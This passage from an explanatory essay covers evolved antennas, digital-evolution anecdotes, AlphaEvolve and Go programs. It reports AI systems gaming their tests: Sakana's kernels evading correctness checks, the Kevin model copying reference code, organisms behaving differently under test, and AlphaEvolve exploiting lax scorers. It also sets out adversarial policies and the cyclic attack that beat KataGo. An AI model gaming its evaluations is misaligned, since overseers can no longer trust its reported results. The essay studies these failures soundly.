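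The search is better documented for an antenna that the group evolved for a later communications satellite. Linden, Hornby and colleagues ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 evaluations each. They improved the best design from each run by random hill climbing, with up to 100,000 evaluations per design, and then put the best 23 through another round. In total, this allowed up to nearly 25 million evaluations, more than two-thirds of them in hill climbing.

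### A new orbit

The first evolved antenna, ST5-3-10, was already in flight-qualification tests when NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to send some signal upwards, at least −5 dBic at every angle from 0° to 40°. ST5-3-10 could not do this because four identical arms placed symmetrically cancel each other's signal directly overhead, whatever their shape.

Here people redirected the search. They allowed only a single arm and banned branches, which had proved hard to make precisely. The satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions a minute, so the team replaced the outlier term with one that penalised uneven signal strength around the circle. They also set a separate target and weight for each angle, giving the most weight to 70° from straight up. In less than a month they had a new design, ST5-33-142-7, and tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard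 Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements.

The antenna project, usually described as a success, included a design that failed when conditions changed. Its score had not covered performance in the overhead direction. The failure did no harm because the engineers knew of the change before launch and could work out its effects.

### Against the helix, and in orbit

Published accounts differ on how the evolved antennas compared with the helix. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call the two first-round designs "comparable in performance" to it. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, both designs outperformed it. In an award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements. That is true,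 but according to the 2003 paper, NASA had also issued a "desired" pattern with more strength near the horizon, the contractor aimed for that, and the mission's managers accepted the result. "Comparable" therefore seems the fairer description of the first round.

Measurements on a mock-up of the satellite seem to favor the evolved antenna more clearly. Linden and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. However, Carlisle and Webb note in *Space Technology 5* that the contractor had shaped the helix's beam for the orbit that was originally planned. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix, but that figure excludes the two years that four computer scientists had spent writing the software.

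The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, each carrying an evolved antenna facing north and a helix antenna facing south. The evolved antennas were the first evolved hardware in space. Carlisle and Webb write that they "performed very well" over the three months after launch, but their description of the antenna gives no measurements from orbit.

### What each device could come to depend on

Layzell's bench held PCs, an oscilloscope, a soldering iron and other things that no user of an oscillator would supply. Any of them could affect the score, so evolved circuits could come to rely on them. The antenna's simulator, NEC4, had the opposite fault of including too little. Bird and colleagues point out that designers simulate only the parts of the world that they think relevant. NEC4 did not simulate a laboratory computer, so no antenna could evolve to rely on one.

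An antenna evolved in simulation could have come to rely on the simulator's infinite metal sheet, which no satellite has, just as evolved creatures in virtual worlds have exploited errors in simulated physics. Several further tests that did not depend on the simulator's assumptions protected NASA from this. The good designs had to work on a sheet of realistic size, then as real wire in the test chamber. There the standing wave ratio of ST5-3-10 was slightly too high, which the team blamed on the test equipment. For the flight hardware, Carlisle and Webb describe a full qualification programme, with vibration, shock, vacuum and temperature tests of the assembled spacecraft.

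The radio also failed its one independent check, with an oscilloscope, at once, which makes the contrast between the two devices less informative. NASA flies only what has passed its tests, so we can infer little from the antenna's success in orbit about how many evolved antennas would have failed without those tests.

The antenna was also easier to simulate. It is a passive piece of metal whose behaviour depends mainly on its shape and the conductors near it, and both are easy to describe. Layzell's oscillators depended on stray electrical properties of particular transistors and switches. When he simulated one with all the stray capacitance he expected it to have, it did not oscillate. He could hardly have evolved it in simulation, so he had to use real hardware, which was exposed to whatever was on or near the bench.

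Bird and colleagues write that constraining evolution makes circuits more robust but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional design. The antenna suggests that this loss is sometimes small. The antenna team fixed the number of arms, forbade branches and selected against sensitivity to small errors, and still got a shape that looked absurd.

### Whether engineers had given up on bent wires

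In *Unnatural Selection* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), Lohn said that evolutionary algorithms are good for exploring "the dark corners of design space", and that people with 25 years in the industry asked whether his antennas really worked. His account fits the wide-exploration explanation, but nothing in the project's papers suggests that antenna engineers had tried crooked wires and abandoned them.

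Engineers had a more mundane reason for avoiding crooked wires. They usually start from a known shape and modify it, as *Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization and computational intelligence* describes, and their optimisation software needs a first guess close to the final design. There is no obvious first guess for a crooked wire. Bruce Blevins, of the laboratory that built the helix, told NASA that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to process 100,000 designs, about 33 every working day, and would still not be guaranteed to find one as good.

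The region was therefore inaccessible, though in a weaker sense than the tone circuit's. An engineer could have simulated the performance of any single bent wire in NEC4, although nobody could calculate Thompson's circuit on paper. People lacked a practical way to test enough wires. Computers had begun to make this possible by the early 1990s, when researchers started evolving antennas, so Lohn's group was not the first to search this region.

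Bird and Layzell also use the word "inaccessible" for the regions that their method can explore, which seems right for the working oscillators but not for the radio. An aerial feeding an amplifier is a very familiar arrangement, and it was surprising only because the task was to evolve an oscillator. Other evolved designs have been familiar too. Lohn told Salon that a number of algorithms had come up with designs that other inventors had already patented.

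## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited their tests

Layzell published his evolved radio, but researchers in his field passed on most stories of this kind by word of mouth. To collect them, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions they received. All contributors of accepted anecdotes became co-authors of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared as a preprint in 2018.

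Most of the accounts are therefore first-hand. The tone circuit is an exception, since Thompson is not among the authors. In the retelling, the circuit works only at the laboratory's temperatures, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson found it to be.

The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories: badly specified fitness functions, accidental discoveries of bugs, results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and parallels with biology. Separating the test exploits from the real inventions is more useful for judging the wide-exploration explanation.

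### Bodies that fell over and bodies that twitched

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, stiff bodies that fell over. When a body topples, its middle moves sideways by about half its height, so a taller body covers more ground. Some creatures went further by adding a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

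Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how far above the ground the block that had started lowest got. Some very tall creatures did almost ten times better, but they weren't jumping either. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high.

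Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω is the rate of the oscillation and Δt the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains only 0.01% per step. A movement ten times faster gains 1% per step, and after 100 steps it has 2.7 times its original energy. Errors like this hardly matter for ordinary swimming, but some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water on the free energy.

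Nick Cheney and colleagues used a later simulator that saved computation by giving creatures with fewer cells longer time steps. Creatures with only a few cells evolved. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

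Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Walking requires several joints to move in rhythm, whereas a tower only has to be tall. A search that builds on whatever scores well early therefore tends to find the tower first, even if it explores very little.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's resources. An organism that performed certain calculations ran faster and so copied itself faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, resistance to harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

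Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment. This required no foresight, because the system deleted fast mutants that behaved the same everywhere and spared any whose code happened to stall on the test inputs. The spared mutants passed that code on to their descendants.

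Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so organisms could no longer tell them apart. Copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and could still copy quickly afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

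### A robot on its back and a robot that spun

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to its legs. They prepared a large collection of gaits in simulation with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate it finds for each cell, rather than favouring the best scores overall. Here, the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground determined a gait's cell, and the score was speed. Five levels for each foot, for example, would give 5⁶, or 15,625, cells.

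The team assumed that the cell with all six numbers at zero would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over. The gait seems to be a real invention, at least in simulation, since the collection was meant to include gaits for a robot that could not use its feet. It also fits the wide-exploration explanation unusually well. People had dismissed the region as impossible, but the algorithm searched it because its designers had programmed it to look for a candidate in every cell.

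The wide-exploration explanation fits Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's robots much less well, although they behaved just as oddly. These physical robots had two wheels and two light sensors, and their task was to drive towards a light. In Valentino Braitenberg's textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the brighter side. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others spun towards it in a series of loops.

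Watson and Ficici found that settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, while Braitenberg's textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance between the wheels, fills a tiny part. Even a small random sample would therefore probably include spinning solutions and miss Braitenberg's. Spinning also kept working at higher motor speeds, tolerated differences between robots better, and left robots stuck in corners less often.

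### Exploits, inventions and a doubtful case

The falling towers, the twitching swimmers and Ofria's organisms are test exploits. A still plainer example comes from GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty code and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order.

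People who need sorted numbers avoid solutions like the empty list because they are useless, not because people have overlooked them. Only inventions such as the elbow walk and the spinning robots support the claim that good solutions lie where people do not look.

The line between the two is sometimes hard to draw, and the collection draws it inconsistently. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, because the experimenters always presented food and poison in turn. The collection classes this as a badly specified fitness function. In another experiment, organisms followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. One evolved to count its steps and stop after a fixed number, exactly at the end, and the collection classes this as a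 result that exceeded expectations. But both solutions rely on a regularity of the test. A fixed count presumably fails on a trail of another length, just as alternation fails when the order changes. Whether the step counter is an invention depends on whether the experimenters wanted an organism for that trail or for trails in general.

### The missing denominator

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but their evidence cannot establish this because they asked only for surprises. Ninety surprises would be routine in a thousand experiments but rare in a hundred thousand, and the number of experiments is unknown because nobody collected the ordinary results. The collection also can't be used to estimate what share of surprises are exploits, since the organisers picked what they called the "greatest hits". Layzell's 20 runs, of which ten produced real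 oscillators, are better evidence of how often one method succeeds, though only for a single task.

Selective reporting can also hide exploits. Lehman and colleagues note that papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and leave out earlier ones spoiled by a bug or flawed scoring. Someone who reads only those papers will underestimate how often exploits occur, though relying only on the collection may lead to an overestimate. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised.

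### Language models as a source of mutations

A newer kind of evolutionary search uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, to alter candidate computer programs. The model receives some of the better programs and writes new versions of them for the next round of scoring. Random changes usually damage a program, but a model trained on human code can make the kinds of changes a programmer might.

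In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced such a system, the AI CUDA Engineer. It writes *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips, and the company claimed that some were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Lange, the technical report's corresponding author, and his colleagues released all the kernels, so outsiders could check them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), one user examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted the flaw had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

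*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how an exploit of this sort can work. The test compares a kernel's output with the answer from a trusted program. Some kernels do nothing, which makes them extremely fast, but they pass because the memory set aside for their output still holds the correct answer.

Systems trained without evolution can exploit their tests too. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write kernels by reinforcement learning and tricked the tests, for example by copying the reference program it was supposed to replace. Evolution and reinforcement learning both selected strongly for a high score, and in both cases the score was an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

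*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study, follows thousands of optimisation attempts by three leading models on two tasks, one of which is also kernel writing. The researchers compare the score a model can see with its results on hidden tasks. Unlike Lehman's collection, the study counts the uneventful attempts along with the exploits, so it can be used to calculate how often exploits occur.

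### Sixty-seven problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same kind of search to mathematics and other fields. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 problems, including the failures. Most of the problems involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of certain shapes. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

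In about two-thirds of the cases, the search found nothing better than people already had. Some of those known results can't be improved, so the search did better than this figure suggests. The language model also pulled the search towards familiar ideas. Tao (2025) recalls in *math discovery at scale* that when the best answer to a problem was a well-known function such as the bell curve, AlphaEvolve often proposed it almost at once. The team had to disguise such problems to get it to try anything else.

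The number of candidates AlphaEvolve tried depended on how the team used it. If each program builds one object directly, the search may examine thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary trial and error. It can still do well because it has an inductive bias towards simplicity: it favours objects that a short program can describe, which tend to be orderly, as the best objects often are. For most problems, though, the team evolved programs that themselves search for an object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model could lead to millions of trials.

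This second method produced some very strange objects. One problem is to find how close a certain ratio, calculated from a function, can come to 1. The earlier record was 0.88922, and AlphaEvolve soon reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. When the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961, with a function of 50,000 steps so irregular that the team found it hard to plot. The function looks odd, but anyone can check the result by calculating the ratio.

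Narrowing the search helped in another case. The task was to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had placed 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but failed to find such an arrangement in many months. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge, and after a few days it found one with 112 points.

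They concluded that AlphaEvolve was best at finding results that were already within reach of existing mathematics, but that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas took too long to find. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. This supports a modest version of the explanation, in which the machine's main advantage is that it can keep searching.

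It is harder to judge how often later systems succeed. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found quantum circuits with lower error than conventionally optimised ones and helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

### Loopholes in mathematical scores

Test exploits also occur in mathematics, because a computer's check is often only an approximation of the mathematical condition. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first version of the scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the differences were too small for the scorer to detect. With a stricter scorer, it found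 polygons in which every corner had three equidistant corners, but never four.

The scorer for a problem about networks had a subtler flaw. The team wanted to know the smallest possible density of triangles for each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 points on a graph of triangle density against link density, and the scorer joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area earning a better score. But the true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc passes below it, through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, and its score was better than the true optimum.

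The team solved this by using the fact that the true curve never falls as links are added and its slope never exceeds 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve can't lie above any of these lines, so the new score could no longer beat the optimum, and the search converged on the right answer.

Conservative scoring also helped with the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. The scorer counted only the parts of a sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found a sofa whose area was within 0.02% of the known best. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

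### Constructions for every size

Most runs searched for the best object of one fixed size. Georgiev and colleagues also used what they call generalizer mode, in which a program receives a size n, builds an object of that size, and is scored on its average over many sizes. They showed the language model earlier solutions only for small n, and found that limiting the data in this way encouraged more general programs.

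The team tried this on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n by n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one bare square. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, and the best uses n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For the competition's grid, where n = 2025, the easy arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best takes 2,112. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the team scored the programs only on perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of these programs on other sizes, its tilings were sometimes optimal and sometimes not. The score gave no advantage to programs that also did well on those sizes, and the best method for perfect squares isn't quite the best for all n.

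A result in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, January 2026) generalised much better. The paper studies the possible orders of a deck of n cards. One order lies above another if it can be reached from the lower one by a series of swaps, each of which increases the number of pairs of cards out of sequence. The orders between two others form an *interval*, and some intervals have the same structure as a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hypercube.

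People had reason to think that very large hypercubes did not exist. With seven cards, 93% of the intervals of length 3 are hypercubes, but only 0.02% of length 9 are, and none of length 10. The team had asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of orders that scored highly on a measure of an interval's complexity, not for hypercubes. The search ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when n was a power of 2.

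The short program writes each card's position in binary and reverses the digits. With eight cards numbered from 0, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The whole order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This list is one end of the interval, and the same list backwards is the other. For n cards, the mathematicians found a hypercube of dimension (n/2) log₂ n in the interval. For 1,024 cards the dimension is 5,120, while an earlier result guarantees only 1,534.

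Little earlier work had addressed the question, so this region seems to have been overlooked rather than abandoned. Geordie Williamson, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

AlphaEvolve's score covered only small decks, just as the tiling score covered only perfect squares, so a high score alone could not show that the pattern would continue. But the program was short enough to understand, and within a few days Ellenberg and colleagues had worked out why it succeeded. They proved that the pattern holds for every power of 2. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) gave a second proof in October.

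## Go programs: move 37 and the cyclic attack

Ellenberg and colleagues could understand their short program by reading it, but nobody can do this with a strong Go program, because its knowledge lies in the weights of a large neural network. To find out how it handles an unfamiliar kind of position, someone has to play that position against it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games.

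### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, used two neural networks to avoid searching nearly all of the possible sequences of moves. The *policy network* gives a probability for every legal move in a position. The team trained it to predict people's moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online server, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team used self-play games by this stronger copy to train the *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position.

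During a game, a tree search combined the two networks. It ran many simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation took the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. When a simulation reached a new position, the value network estimated the winner, and a faster, cruder program played the game to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two results and updated Q with that average for every move along the line. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations.

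Suppose two moves have the same Q, but P is 0.3 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The search will run about 3,000 simulations through the first move before its bonus u falls to that of the second, which is still untried.

AlphaGo's search was narrow. In its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. Silver and colleagues also tried using the stronger, self-taught policy network to propose moves in the search, and AlphaGo played worse. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If so, much of the variety in AlphaGo's search came from the human games it had learned from.

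### Move 37

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo, built in a similar way, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In the second game, AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit* on move 37. It placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line, to press White towards the edge.

The usual rule of thumb is that a stone on the fifth line is too far from the edge to fight for territory there and too near it to have much influence on the centre. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player pointed out that the professional Takemiya had made similar moves even higher, on the sixth line, and would probably approve of move 37. The web page *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* exaggerates when it claims that professionals had followed a rule against fifth-line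 shoulder hits for 2,500 years.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that presumably came from the policy network. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked this one about 30 times as often, so the network had evidently learned that people avoid it.

Still, moves this improbable are not very rare in human play. If 200 of the empty points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would choose one of them about once every 50 moves. Most of those moves would be mistakes, but move 37 apparently was not. Kierulf (2016) writes in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that move 37 made sense of some earlier moves that had broken with professional habit, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger open-source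 program, would have made one other exchange first and then played on the same point. But KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo, so its agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

AlphaGo could choose a move that it rated so unlikely for a human because the prior probability, P, only affects how much the search explores a move. Simulations of the move must have kept giving good results until its high average value, Q, made up for the tiny bonus it got from P. Part of those results came from the value network, which had learned from millions of self-play games.

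Any player could have made move 37. Most had dismissed moves like it but had not entirely abandoned them. Google wrote that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". That description fits move 37 well if the move is credited to AlphaGo's judgement of the resulting positions rather than to the number of moves it examined during the game.

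### Lee's move 78

Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth, he made move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered it badly and lost the game, its only loss of the match. According to Google DeepMind, the move became known as "God's Touch".

The formula for choosing moves may explain why AlphaGo let this happen. The search also used P to simulate the opponent's replies, so a strong reply with a very low P might have received few simulations. AlphaGo could then have entered a line of play that lost to that reply. This does not explain AlphaGo's bad answer to Lee's move, because the search could start with his stone already on the board. The networks had probably misjudged the new position as well.

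Lee found his move without simulating thousands of games, so people can also find good moves that other people would almost never play.

### Learning without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, without human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In each position, a tree search recommended moves that were usually stronger than those the network would have picked alone. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to agree more closely with the search and to predict the winner more accurately. Each improved network made the next search stronger.

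After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. During training it rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. It was much slower than human beginners to learn *ladders*, long zigzag captures that are among the first things people learn. A second network of the same design, trained on human games, was better at predicting professionals' moves but lost to the self-taught one.

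Self-play is a form of exploration because each improvement in the program leads to positions a weaker version would not have reached. The program learns only from its own games, so its play can develop very differently from the way human play did.

### How professionals played afterwards

If people had been neglecting good moves, their play should have improved once programs showed them some. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

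To measure the quality of a move, they had KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after it and after the move KataGo preferred. Then

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move in the game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game in the data. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 scores 50.

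The quality of human players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The novelty of their moves rose sharply at the same time, even though novelty tends to fall as more sequences enter the record of past games.

Shin and colleagues then compared the move that made each game new with the other moves, adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Before the strong programs appeared, the novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than the others on average. Afterwards, the novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

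The researchers tested whether the professionals had only memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer follow a known sequence by move 21. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the change, so that copying those moves would not count as new.

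The study used KataGo to score the players' moves, which is a weakness. Players who studied with such programs may have copied their habits, including any bad ones, and this would also raise the players' scores. The effect probably accounts for little of the improvement, because KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary play. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

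Even so, this is good evidence for premise 3 of the wide-exploration explanation, that good solutions lie in the part of the space that people leave out. Professionals could play the better moves once they had seen what the programs did, so these had been within their reach. Players may even have abandoned a few of them in the strict sense. The quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen, and Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to appreciate them, and gone back to worse ones.

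### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Millions of games of self-play also left KataGo with a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found it by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

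A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won on a technicality by inducing KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training.

The new adversary found what they call the *cyclic attack*. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on the ordinary KataGo, without the rule about passing:

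| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but the network that guides it is the same one that misevaluates the ring of stones.

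The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so it can't have covered more of the game than KataGo's training did. It found the weakness because its training rewarded it for beating KataGo specifically.

People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the weakness before the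 automated search did.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the cyclic attack, and new adversaries beat all of them. This is surprising because people understand the attack well enough to teach a novice how to avoid it, and Go programs are far stronger than any novice.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, the latest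 they tested, using 65,536 simulations per move.

Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, as if it could then capture one back. The recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

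For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations but only 4% when it ran 4,096, so the training had given some protection.

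The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety locally, and that this would fail for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary using a cyclic attack beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had not played it in training, occasionally won.

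### Why self-play missed the ring

With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If both sides misjudge an endangered ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, and the games don't correct the mistake.

More games would not necessarily help. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 1,600 simulations per move, or about 1.6 trillion in total if a game lasts 200 moves. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even if every simulation had reached a different one, the run would have covered fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁹. A program can play well after seeing so few positions only because it generalises from them. This worked for the corner sequences that professionals later adopted but failed for rings of stones. The programs' ordinary games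 did not reveal this difference.

Poor coverage is not the whole explanation, because KataGo trained on a great many rings over the nine rounds. The variants that still beat it differed mainly in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and all the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training without learning what they had in common.

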